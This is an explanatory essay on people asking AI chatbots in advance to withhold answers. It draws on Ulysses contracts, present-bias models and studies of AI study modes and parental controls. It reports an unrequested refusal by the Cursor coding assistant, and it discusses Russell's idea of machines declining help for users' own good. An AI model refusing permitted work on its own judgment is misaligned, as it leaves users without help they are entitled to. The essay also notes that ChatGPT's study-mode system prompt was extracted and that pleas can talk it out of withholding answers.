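# Binding oneself to an AI that withholds help

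## What does it mean to ask an AI to withhold help from you?

A person who is learning a skill, or trying not to lose one, can ask an AI system ahead of time to refuse certain kinds of help. For example, a student in a first programming course tells a chatbot on Sunday evening to give her only hints for the coming week instead of finished code, because she wants to be able to write the programs herself. On Thursday night, her program still crashes and the assignment is due in the morning, so she tells the same chatbot to write the full solution. The chatbot now has two conflicting instructions from the same person.

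The Sunday instruction is the earlier request and the Thursday demand is the later request. On Sunday the student wanted competence preservation, which means keeping or building a person's ability to do a task without AI. Chatbots decline requests for many other reasons, but those refusals mostly protect other people. Here only the student stands to gain from the refusal she is complaining about.

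### The Ulysses contract

The arrangement is much older than computers. In Homer's *Odyssey*, in Samuel Butler's translation (1900), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax, and adds that he may listen himself if the men first lash him to the mast. He passes this on to the crew and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. When the Sirens sing, Ulysses signals by frowning that he wants to get loose, and two of his men add stronger ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take the wax from their ears and untie him. The Sirens promise that whoever stops to listen will go away wiser, so they tempt him with knowledge, much like a chatbot might.

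Philosophers have generalized the story. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) describes a Ulysses contract as an agreement in which one person gets another to hold her to her present intentions later, and to ignore her when she tries to take back the permission. Such a contract needs an earlier request, a party who will carry it out, a later request that the person foresees, and an instruction to ignore that later request.

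By this standard, the student's Sunday message may not be a Ulysses contract. "Give me only hints this week" states a preference, and people often revise their preferences, so a chatbot that gave her the solution on Thursday would not have broken an agreement. Adding "and if I ask for the solution, say no" would make the message a Ulysses contract, because it shows that she anticipated asking. Suppose she included that instruction.

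The modern use of the term comes largely from medicine. An advance directive is a document in which a patient tells doctors in advance how to treat her, usually so that they can carry out her wishes. Bell notes in *Thwarting the diseased will* that Ulysses contracts, which some clinicians and scholars have advocated for mental health care and addiction treatment, are unusual among directives because they aim to thwart wishes that the patient expects to have. A psychiatric patient who signs one often expects an episode in which she can no longer judge her own situation. The student expects no such episode, since on Thursday she will be tired and cross but still fully competent.

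Homer's contract also has no procedure for getting out early. It ends when the singing fades. Other commitments allow revocation, which means ending them early by a procedure they provide. The student might have told the chatbot on Sunday to give her the solution if she still wanted it an hour after asking. That hour would be a release delay, the wait between requesting release and getting it.

### Choosing to have fewer options

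Ulysses and the student are both practising self-binding, also called precommitment: acting now to remove a later option or make it more costly. The economist Thomas Schelling tried to explain why this seems a strange thing to want in a pair of 1982 lectures, published as *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. He observes that a traveller who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his hotel room has a television, but sometimes asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch. On Sunday, the student could likewise ask the chatbot to prepare a worked example on loops for Thursday, which would serve a wish she expects to have, or ask it to refuse her the solution, which would work against one.

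Schelling distinguishes self-binding from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who likes different food at breakfast and at dinner is not in conflict with himself, because when he plans dinner in the morning he wants his evening tastes to decide. Someone who binds herself wants to settle a later choice now, knowing that she would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. Schelling's examples include piano practice and daily exercise, which he lists under perseverance, and a week of programming exercises plainly belongs with them. He notes that some of these resolutions fail for lack of serious dedication, and that people who do manage to bind themselves to a programme may find it boring and regret it.

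A common explanation for the reversal is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads a person to abandon her plan when the time comes to act on it. Philosophers often describe the conflict in terms that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1971. Course notes from Pomona College explain that, in his distinction, a first-order desire is a desire to do something and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. On Thursday the student wants the solution, and if any of Sunday's resolve is left, she also wants not to want it. If none is left, she has changed her mind and feels no inner conflict, and the chatbot cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

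A commitment device is any arrangement for binding oneself. A hard device makes breaking the commitment impossible or attaches a material penalty to it, such as a forfeited deposit. A soft device carries a mainly psychological penalty. A smoker who tells her friends that she is quitting, for example, risks only their remarks if she fails. Some software already serves as a commitment device for screen time. *SwitchTube* (2026) uses the term "commitment interface" for a tool that enforces a goal the user sets, such as a browser extension that locks her out of Facebook after thirty minutes a day. These tools differ greatly in strictness. Users of Apple's Screen Time can easily ignore their limits, whereas a research tool called GoalKeeper locked people out of their phones for increasingly long periods once they exceeded their goal. According to *SwitchTube*, strong enforcement helps people reach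 their goals but often frustrates them enough that they stop using the tool.

The student's instruction could be a soft or a hard commitment device. If the chatbot yields as soon as she insists, the device is very soft, because breaking it causes her only a little embarrassment. If her account locks the setting until the following Sunday, the device is harder, though she can still open a different chatbot.

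The difference matters more than it may seem to, and a recent economic model helps to show why. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, study a junior researcher who chooses in each period between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays more in the next period. While she is unskilled she can also hand the work to an AI, which improves her chance of success today but keeps her unskilled. In a standard model the AI could not make her worse off, because she could always ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine add a cost of resisting temptation. The value of a period becomes

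u = r − α(τ − r)² + δr′

where r is what she earns now, r′ is what she earns next period, δ is the weight she puts on next period, and α measures how hard self-control is for her. The remaining term, τ, is the most she could have expected to earn right now. The middle part of the formula is therefore the price of passing up the best immediate payoff within reach. It is zero if she takes that payoff and grows with the amount she forgoes, so an AI that she declines to use can still cost her something.

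As an invented example, suppose the unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI, α is 1, and success on the long project is worth 1.5 after discounting. If there is no AI, doing the long project by herself is worth 0.6 − 0.4² = 0.44. If there is an AI that she declines to use, the same work is worth 0.6 − 0.8² = −0.04. The work is the same in both cases, so the whole loss comes from the strain of not using the AI.

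In this model, then, a tempted learner can gain when someone removes an option. But Fudenberg and Levine find the reverse under some conditions, where the arrival of AI leads the researcher to acquire skill she would otherwise have gone without. They also do not distinguish a tutor that gives hints from a machine that gives solutions, so the student's request has no exact counterpart in their model. Still, their formula suggests a limit to soft devices, because the effort of resisting temptation depends on which options are available, and a solution the student can get by asking twice is still available. She may keep her resolution all week but have to resist temptation every evening, an effort that a locked setting would have spared her.

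### The paternalism objection

The wider worry is enfeeblement, the gradual loss of human skill and self-reliance as people hand more tasks to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers some short-run evidence from experiments in which people who lost access to an AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the long-run argument well before that. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he proposes machines whose only purpose is to realize human preferences, and he reasons that people, in the long run, prefer not to become enfeebled. A well-designed machine would therefore sometimes decline to help, as parents at some point decline to tie a child's shoelaces.

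An obvious objection to the comparison with parents is paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A machine that treats adults as parents treat children is close to a textbook case. A child cannot yet judge what tying laces is worth, but an adult who asks for code usually can judge what programming is worth to her. She may also have reasons that the machine has no information about. Perhaps she is a biologist who needs one script and never intends to write another. Russell's machine would set aside the preference she has just typed in favour of one it has attributed to her, based on what people in general want in the long run.

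When one chatbot among many refuses to help, it is fair to say that the refusal does not interfere with the user, since she can take her question elsewhere. This is less convincing if every assistant would refuse the same question, or if her employer permits only one. And an obstacle that someone puts in her way for her own good, against her stated wish, is paternalistic even when it is easy to get around.

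Something like this may already have happened. *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) reports a complaint from a user of the coding assistant Cursor who was building a racing game. He wrote on the company's forum that after 750 to 800 lines of code, Cursor stopped and told him to develop the rest of the logic himself so that he would understand it. *AI tool tells user to learn coding*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that he was on a trial version and that a trial limit may have been the real cause. The story rests on one forum post, so it is weak evidence of how often assistants behave this way. But it illustrates the problem with a refusal nobody asked for, because the user couldn't tell whether it was meant to help him learn or to increase the company's sales.

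Self-paternalism, which means restricting one's own later choices for one's own good, is supposed to meet the objection. The student gets the same refusal on Thursday night that Russell's machine might have given her, but she, not the AI, decided that programming was worth the trouble and chose which help to give up and for how long. The biologist makes no such request and gets her script. The chatbot can rely on a record of what each person asked for, without judging which skills are good for people.

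Self-paternalism answers the charge that the AI invented the restriction, but it does not yet explain why the student's earlier choice should outrank her later one. *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a University of Utah dissertation that defends such agreements, holds that the original one was justified because it protected Ulysses' autonomy and his plans for the future. It also considers the objection that modern contracts, which psychiatrists wanted for the treatment of mental illness, are unjustifiably paternalistic. Prior consent did not settle that dispute, and it is unlikely to settle the one about chatbots. The student chose the restriction on Sunday, but on Thursday the chatbot enforces it against a competent adult who says she has changed her mind. Schelling asks whether we may keep a promise to frustrate someone after he has released us from it. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, puts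 the same puzzle to his graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

### Who set the restriction?

The self-paternalism argument works only for restrictions that the user chose, and these are hard to recognize from the conversation alone. A student who asks a chatbot a question and gets a hint instead of an answer sees the same screen whether she, her university, or the company that built the chatbot set the restriction.

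Suppose instead that the instructor has configured the course chatbot to give only hints, and the student had no say in it. Or suppose she is fourteen and her father has set up the account. These restrictions are imposed on her. They may be reasonable, but their justification is the instructor's or the parent's role, not her consent. Political theorists have struggled with the same distinction. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* recounts how Jon Elster, who had used the Ulysses story to explain constitutions, came to doubt the comparison, because Ulysses binds only himself while people who write a constitution mainly bind later generations who never agreed to it. Homer's story includes both arrangements, since Ulysses chose to be tied up but also imposed the wax on his crew.

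People sometimes approve of restraint imposed on an adult. Schelling begins his lectures with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterizes his severed leg, and he thinks nobody doubts that they were right to ignore his pleas. In his retelling, Ahab does not ask beforehand to be held down. The restraint is justified by the wound and by Ahab's apparent lack of any grievance afterwards. A late programming assignment is not comparable to such a wound, so anyone who wants to impose hints on adults for their own good needs another argument. *Brainrot* (2026) offers one based on addiction. It argues that "hard measures" are most likely necessary to protect users of generative AI, especially the most vulnerable, and urges researchers to build systems that promote the practice of skills. It acknowledges that the effects of its proposals still need testing.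 Other people design this protection for the user, so Ulysses' example does not support it.

Developers also set some restrictions by default. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists obstacles that designers have built into software. One interface withholds the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so that the user can form her own hypothesis, and another requires her to make a decision on her own before it shows the AI's recommendation. A user can encounter such a design without having thought about her skills. If she can turn the restriction off but doesn't, that is weak evidence that she wants it, because she may not know that she can.

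A study mode, meaning a chatbot setting that guides the user with questions and hints instead of giving the answer right away, can belong to any of these arrangements. The developer writes it and may switch it on for everyone, a school may lock it on for its pupils, or a student may turn it on herself. Asking who made the earlier request and who can revoke it helps identify the arrangement, but the answers are sometimes unclear. For example, an instructor may only recommend the study mode but be able to see which students have enabled it. A student who turns it on knowing that the instructor can check has made a request only in a qualified sense. The self-paternalism argument applies to her only to the extent that she could comfortably have left it off.

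## Why do people ask for answers they had planned to work out?

On Sunday, the student already expects to want more than hints by Thursday, even if she learns nothing new about the assignment. Economic models of present bias show how this can happen and roughly how strong a commitment must be to hold her to her plan.

### Present bias

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as he expected. He gave two reasons people may weigh future dates differently. One is the calendar date itself. Champagne next September 26 may matter more to someone because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in January as in August. The other is how far away the date is, so its weight changes as it comes closer.

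Strotz proved that when a person discounts future dates by how far away they are, his plan will survive reconsideration only if the discount rate is constant. Each further day of waiting then reduces a date's importance by the same proportion, so the relative importance of two future dates stays the same as they approach. With any other pattern of discounting, he will generally abandon the plan that looks best today. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in this inconsistency, provided the person takes it into account. Someone who cannot or will not precommit can choose the best plan that he will actually follow, which for the student might mean going without help for one exercise instead of a whole week.

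Later economists reduced the problem to two numbers. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), use a version that Phelps and Pollak had proposed in 1968. At time t, a person values what lies ahead as

U = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

where u is how good or bad each period is when she lives through it. The discount factor δ, which is at most 1, captures ordinary impatience and shrinks each period a little more than the one before. The other number, β, applies once to everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and keeps her plans. If β is below 1, she has present bias.

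O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would put the task off. Setting β at 0.5 and δ at 1 gives this pattern. In February the two options feel like 3.5 and 4 hours, because both are in the future. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, while the eight still feel like 4.

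The student's case works the same way. Suppose her β is also 0.5 and her δ is 1. Writing the program alone takes effort worth 6 now and brings benefits worth 10 later, in skill and better exam results. Using the chatbot's solution takes no effort and brings benefits worth 2 later, because she at least hands something in.

| | Working alone | Taking the answer | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | working alone |
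| On Thursday | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | the answer |

She values programming as much on Thursday as she did on Sunday, since the 10 and the 2 stay the same. But on Sunday the effort was in the future along with the benefits, so β halved everything, and by Thursday the effort is immediate and counts in full. With these payoffs, she would have kept to her plan if her bias were milder, with a β above 0.75.

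On Thursday she prefers taking the answer by a margin of 2, so a device that holds her to the plan must impose an immediate penalty of more than 2 for taking it. If 6 stands for three hours of frustrating work, then 2 is about an hour of it. Turning off the hints-only setting with one click takes her a second, which is far less than an hour's work. A later penalty would have to be more than 4, because β halves that too. On Sunday, she would accept an immediate nuisance of up to 1 to secure Thursday's work. The device should therefore be fairly easy to set up and much harder to undo, whereas an ordinary switch is equally easy to turn on and off.

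A good hint could also keep her to the plan without any penalty. If it brought Thursday's effort below 4 and she learned just as much, she would prefer to do the work.

### Knowing that one will give in

The student will look for a commitment device only if she expects to need one. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person sophisticated if she knows exactly what her later preferences will be, and naive if she believes they will match her present ones. Two people with the same β can differ in how well they predict their later preferences. A naive student compares 2 with 1 on Sunday, assumes she will make the same comparison on Thursday, and sees no point in restricting the chatbot. A sophisticated student foresees the −1 and asks for a lock. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore take alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that tie up money until December) as evidence that some people are sophisticated.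 They also note that smokers keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lack today, and they think people are generally partly sophisticated and partly naive.

Being partly naive can be worse than being fully naive. Suppose the student's β is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.7. She then expects working alone to be worth −6 + 7 = 1 on Thursday and the answer to be worth 1.4, so she thinks a penalty of 1 is more than enough to stop her from taking the answer. But on Thursday the answer is worth 2 more to her than working alone. She takes it anyway and incurs the penalty, which leaves her worse off than a classmate who never thought about the problem and so set no penalty.

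People can also overestimate how much they need to be protected from temptation. Ek and Samahita (2019), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, had 289 students at a Czech university watch a changing four-digit number for half an hour and paid them for reporting it correctly at five random moments. Before a second round, the students learned that a new button would let them surf the internet but end their earnings, and they stated how much they would pay to have it removed. A coin toss and a random price decided whose button was removed, so Ek and Samahita could observe many students who had wanted it gone but still had to face it. They found that 23% had offered more than the temptation cost them in earnings, and fewer than 5% had offered less. Some may have been paying to avoid the strain of resisting, which Fudenberg and Levine include in their model, but 17% had still offered too much once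 that strain was counted. A student who asks for a lock may therefore be wrong about needing one, at least when the temptation is as mild as this one.

### New information and deadlines

Present bias is only one reason someone might ask for only hints on Sunday and then a full solution on Thursday. Having the AI refuse the second request is the wrong remedy for most of the others.

She may have learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, illustrate this with a well-known experiment on snacks. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. People with consistent preferences could switch in the same way, even though it looks like present bias. Suppose each of them has a 20% chance of feeling so full on the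 day that the healthy snack is better by 5, and an 80% chance that the unhealthy one is better by 1. A week ahead, they choose the healthy snack because it is better on average, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. On the day, the 80% who don't feel so full switch to the unhealthy one.

The same arithmetic could apply to programming exercises. If one exercise in five teaches a student a great deal and the rest are tedious repetition, it may be sensible for her to start each one planning to do it herself, then drop most of them once she sees what they involve. An AI bound to withhold help would make her worse off by pushing her to finish the repetitive ones.

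This makes a large difference to measurement. Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who plans to divide a chore equally between two days but, when the first day comes, does 45% of it on average. The same data imply a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assume she learned in the meantime and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. (A β above 1 would mean a bias towards the future.) They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, such data rule out consistent preferences only if the later choice always reverses the earlier ranking of some pair of options, which rarely happens.

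A better test uses prices. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in the published version of the paper, show that time inconsistency can be identified if people can state their preferences in terms of something whose value to them stays the same, such as money in the distant future. One could ask the student every Sunday, and again every Thursday, how much money, paid in six months, she would need to do the exercise herself. New information should raise the Thursday figure in some weeks and lower it in others, leaving its average equal to the Sunday average. Present bias should make the Thursday figure higher on average.

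A more obvious explanation is that a deadline is close. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) reports that around half of the students named time pressure as an important influence on how they used AI for an essay that involved programming. Several used it even though they seemed reluctant to. One student felt that he had handed over too much of the work, so he enlarged his project to make sure he still put in a fair amount of effort.

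These students had about three weeks, and most said the essay took only a couple of days. Many were short of time because they had put the work off or had other tasks to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin predict this kind of procrastination when a task requires immediate effort and people are naive, so they keep postponing it, believing they will do it tomorrow. Present bias may therefore have helped create the time pressure that later seems to be the whole explanation.

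Offering the student an extension on Thursday would help show whether she is only short of time or present-biased. If she is only short of time, she will probably go back to asking for hints. If she is present-biased, she will probably want the solution anyway, or leave the program for another evening. It would also help to ask her on Sunday whether her rule should make an exception for a program that still crashes at midnight. If she says yes, the Thursday request is part of her plan.

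### Misjudging one's own use of AI

People may also rely on AI more than they intend because they don't know how much they rely on it, or because they overestimate what it saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks took under five minutes each, and many were trivial, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Participants who only stated how they would prefer to do the tasks chose AI for 33% of them, while those who did the tasks with a chatbot on the page used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%.

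AI also saved much less time than people expected. They predicted it would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions, AI users were about 10 seconds slower, since typing a prompt often took longer than answering. In the third study, people who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the following ones, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two alone.

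None of this shows a failure of self-control, because the participants had not resolved to do without AI and nobody was trying to learn addition. Since different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the first study does not show that any particular person misjudged herself. A single prompt counted as use, even if the participant was just curious. The results do show that a population's beliefs differed from its behaviour, and the student could make a similar error. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated the effort of working alone. If the student expects the program to take 6 units of effort when it would really take 3, working is actually worth −3 + 5 = 2 on Thursday, against 1 for the answer. An accurate estimate would then be enough to keep her to her plan, even with a β of 0.5. However, the finding comes from five-minute tasks and may not apply to an evening of debugging.

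For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude in the United States, who uploaded their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in all. The researchers studied whether people asked the AI to settle personal questions ("Does this text mean that she is upset?") or to help them think, for example by listing ways to read the text. A language model sorted the messages, and each participant then saw a report on their own use.

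Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent way of using AI for such questions. The group tended to underestimate how often they asked for a verdict and overestimate how often they asked for help in reaching their own. After seeing the report, 35 expressed surprise. 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for verdicts.

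Many of the 23 who were using AI more than they would like had only just found out what they were doing. They had not yet resolved to use it less, so their use is weak evidence of a self-control problem. One participant's comment comes closer to the student's situation. This person tended to let AI decide when under stress or facing a big decision, and wanted to figure things out alone once life went back to normal. However, the questions were personal and unrelated to studying. Also, 52 of the 139 people who qualified returned to take part, so they may have been unusually curious about their habits.

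Keeping such a record for longer would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who had only misjudged her use should cut back once she knows the real figures, without any lock. If she has seen them and still asks for the solution every Thursday, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions right after the report, so their study doesn't show how many acted on them.

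### Not wanting the skill very much

Perhaps the student never cared much about programming. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) argues that, before AI, students who cared only about their grades still learned, because good grades required reading, searching and writing. With AI, students who value learning less are more likely to delegate the work. That value includes both the student's own interest and outside rewards such as grades and the returns to skill.

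In the earlier example, if the later benefit of working alone is 5 instead of 10, the student prefers the answer from the start. On Sunday, working is worth 0.5 × (5 − 6) = −0.5 and the answer is worth 1, and on Thursday the answer is again worth more. In that case, she asked for hints only because she thought a good student should. One could test whether this explains her request by offering her, on Sunday, a finished solution for delivery on Thursday. She should turn it down if she has present bias and accept it if she doesn't want the skill.

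In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), 98 pupils aged 14 and 15 at three German secondary schools used an AI tutor to practise mathematics for an upcoming exam. Before the chat, each pupil selected goals from a list of eight. Most chose step-by-step examples (82.9%) and most chose tips and strategies (80.3%), but only 11.8% chose to get just the final solutions. In the chat, an average of 24.9% of a pupil's requests for help were "executive", meaning they sought a finished solution instead of a hint or explanation.

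Pupils who had said they wanted final solutions asked for them more often, with executive requests making up 46.4% of their total against 19.2% for the other pupils. Pupils who had said they wanted explanations, worked steps or a check on their understanding were not significantly more likely to ask for them. Still, three quarters of all requests were for hints and explanations, which counts against the idea that the pupils' good intentions collapsed under temptation. The pupils had also chosen between four and five goals on average, too many to be a firm plan, and more than a third had said they wanted to finish as quickly as possible. Abdelghani and colleagues suggest that pupils may know which uses of AI are desirable without knowing how to carry them out, in which case they need to learn how to ask. The study therefore shows a gap between intention and behaviour, but its cause is unclear.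 The size of the gap is also provisional, because an AI model classified the messages and experts had not finished checking its work.

### Students who broke their own rules

The closest match to the student's situation is a study of an intermediate Python course. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026) asked 217 students to write contracts with their learning goals and their own rules for using AI. One student planned to ask AI only after trying alone for 30 to 40 minutes. Nobody enforced the rules, and students received a small amount of credit for completing the exercise. They returned to their contracts after each of two midterm exams.

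Of the 185 students who completed the last reflection, 58% said that the process had changed how they thought about AI. Another 13% said they forgot about the contract between checkpoints, which a reminder might have prevented. And 11% (21 students) said they abandoned their rules under pressure, including one who described using AI after starting an assignment "way too last minute". Padiyath and colleagues observe that keeping such rules takes self-control in hundreds of separate decisions, whereas using AI freely takes none.

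Those 21 students are the best candidates for present bias in any of these studies, because they had made a plan, said they valued it and then acted against it. But the deadline explanation fits many of them equally well, and the study did not include an extension or a price that could distinguish the two explanations. The figure depends on what students chose to admit to their instructors and leaves out the 32 who never handed in the last reflection.

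Some students in the course did show the foresight that O'Donoghue and Rabin call sophistication. When Padiyath and colleagues asked how to improve the contract, one student proposed a feature for limiting one's own time with AI, like a screen-time limit. Another wanted an AI tool that would ask the user questions before giving the correct code.

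## How do study modes and tutoring tools withhold answers?

Tools like the one the second student wanted already exist. Khan Academy, an American education nonprofit, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Anthropic gave its chatbot Claude a learning mode in April 2025, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that July. Google's learning tools include an assistant called Learning Coach, according to a comparison of several chatbots' learning modes in the newsletter Wonder Tools.

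Khanmigo, learning mode and study mode withhold answers in much the same way, by replying with questions and hints. They differ a good deal in who can turn this off and how quickly. For a student who expects to want the answer later, that difference matters at least as much as the quality of the hints.

### Inside ChatGPT's study mode

Suppose the student opens study mode on Thursday night by typing @study in the message box and picking Study from the list. She then describes her crashing program. Study mode runs on the same model as ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the difference is in the custom system instructions, which OpenAI places before the conversation and the model processes along with whatever the user types. OpenAI wrote them with teachers, scientists and teaching specialists. They direct the model to keep the learner active and curious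 without overloading her, to get her to reflect on how she is learning, and to give feedback she can act on.

ChatGPT's first replies in study mode are mostly questions. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it may ask, for example, what the student already knows, where she got stuck and what step she would try next. OpenAI advises students to put their level, the exact topic and any deadline in their first message, which should save a round of questions. If the student has left memory on, ChatGPT may also use her earlier chats, for example to consider her learning goals.

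ChatGPT then gives her hints in small sections. If her program has a loop that never ends, ChatGPT might ask her what value the counter has after the second pass. Once she has found the bug, it can check her understanding with a quiz or an open question and comment on her reply.

At some point the student types that she just wants the code. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), ChatGPT responds to such a demand by reminding her that working it out on her own is a better way to learn. She might have asked a friend on Sunday to tell her the same thing. But OpenAI acknowledges that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer, and it advises users to ask for hints or step-by-step guidance when that happens. This advice helps a student who wanted a hint and got the solution by accident, but not one who has been trying to get the solution, because she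 would have to enforce the rule against herself.

Some lapses probably result from using written instructions to withhold answers. OpenAI said at launch that it chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly as students gave feedback, and that it accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" in return. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. As long as the withholding rests on instructions, whether a student gets the answer may depend on how she phrases her plea, because the model receives both the instructions and the plea as text. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, a post on his blog, reports that he got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions on launch day. He thought they were genuine because several approaches produced the same text.

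The student can also turn off ChatGPT's study mode without arguing with it, by putting the cursor next to the Study label in the message box and pressing Backspace. OpenAI presented this at launch as a feature, under the heading "Flexibility", and there is a fair case for it. Someone learning to write loops may have a question in the same conversation about installing software. If she doesn't want to learn about installation, a Socratic dialogue on it would waste her time.

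The students OpenAI quoted at launch had a different problem from hers. One had tried many times to learn a technical concept and finally understood it after three hours with study mode. She plainly wanted to understand it throughout, so her success tells us little about someone who wanted to understand on Sunday and has stopped caring by Thursday night. OpenAI and Common Sense Media also differ somewhat on whether study mode suits homework. OpenAI recommended it for homework help, among other things. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* describes it as a tool for learning, not for completing homework, and recommends it mainly for test preparation, understanding concepts and studying alone. It also warns parents that students have to choose the mode actively, while regular ChatGPT remains available.

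That last warning points to a more basic problem than the Backspace key for anyone who wants to bind herself. An adult turns study mode on in a particular chat. A student who does so on Sunday has to choose it again when she opens a new chat on Thursday, just when she would rather not. Study mode can therefore help her carry out her resolution only while she still holds it.

### The controls that OpenAI added later

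At launch, parents and administrators could not lock students into study mode either. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, said in a briefing that the company was not offering tools for this but might explore them in the future. The article concludes that it would take a committed student to use study mode.

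In spring 2026, even a committed student might have had trouble finding ChatGPT's study mode. A subscriber to the Pro plan complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Restore "Study and Learn" mode for Pro / Plus users*, that the option had disappeared from the menu and seemed to be available only on the education plan. Cognitive Resonance's *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, by a fierce critic of chatbots in schools, recounts a debate with James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning. Donovan confirmed that people using ordinary ChatGPT could no longer select study mode. He said ChatGPT would instead detect when a student was trying to study and hold back answers automatically. OpenAI's press team later told the critic that typing a slash in the message box still brought up the mode. This worked on the web but apparently not in the mobile app.

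Study mode has since returned to the menus, and OpenAI now offers it on every plan. But a user who had planned her term around it would have lost it, or thought she had, through no choice of her own. She could not rely on it as Ulysses relied on the mast. Automatic detection is also a poor substitute for an earlier request, because the company has to guess what the user wants. It could easily misclassify the biologist who needs a single script as a student trying to learn.

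The controls that Belsky had mentioned as a possibility arrived in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI added a note to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its announcement of parental controls, that parents who had linked their account to a teenager's could now make study mode the default for every new chat. In August, OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which describes a version of ChatGPT for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. This version includes study hours, a schedule of times when new chats start in study mode, and homework reminders, which direct a teenager to study mode when she seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* points out that teenagers can ignore these reminders, and recommends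 that parents schedule study hours after school.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a teenager cannot change the settings her parent manages while their accounts are linked. However, the study settings only determine how a new chat starts. They do not apply to existing chats, GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT) or Projects (folders of related chats). A fifteen-year-old can therefore reopen an old chat about her maths homework during study hours and ask for the answer there. OpenAI does not make clear whether she can also turn off study mode in a new chat once it has started.

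She can also unlink the accounts whenever she likes. OpenAI then notifies her parent, so the main deterrent is the conversation that follows at home. If she is as present-biased as the student, a conversation that her parent puts off from tonight until breakfast has to be twice as unpleasant to deter her as much as one that starts right away.

Parents can set quiet hours, a much stricter control that blocks the teenager's access to ChatGPT altogether at set times. Because quiet hours block hints too, a parent who wants a child to learn with some help but without finished solutions has to use the weaker setting.

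This is mostly a way for parents to restrain teenagers, but a teenager can use some of it to bind herself. OpenAI lets teenagers start the process by inviting a parent to link accounts. If a girl does this on Sunday and asks her mother to switch on study mode, the arrangement is quite close to a Ulysses contract, because only her mother can change the setting and her mother is notified if the girl unlinks the accounts. According to OpenAI's announcement, teenagers can also choose study hours themselves, although its help pages describe only a schedule set by parents. If they can, this is the closest any of these products comes to the student's Sunday request, since a teenager would decide in advance how ChatGPT responds at a set time. If she could also delete the schedule on Thursday, it would still be a soft device.

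The student with the crashing program is an adult, so none of these options are available to her. OpenAI removes parental controls when it identifies a user as 18 or older, and the schedules it describes are for teenagers. They would have suited the Python student who wished for something like a screen-time limit on AI better if that student had been under 18.

A university could impose study mode on a student, whether or not she asked for it. In some workspaces on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions, an administrator can require study mode. ChatGPT then applies it automatically to regular chats and gives students no option to turn it off. A student who wants a direct answer has to ask the administrator to change the setting. Administrators seldom reply late at night, so this can create an unintended delay. Like the parental settings, the requirement doesn't cover GPTs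 or Projects.

### A tutor with no answer mode

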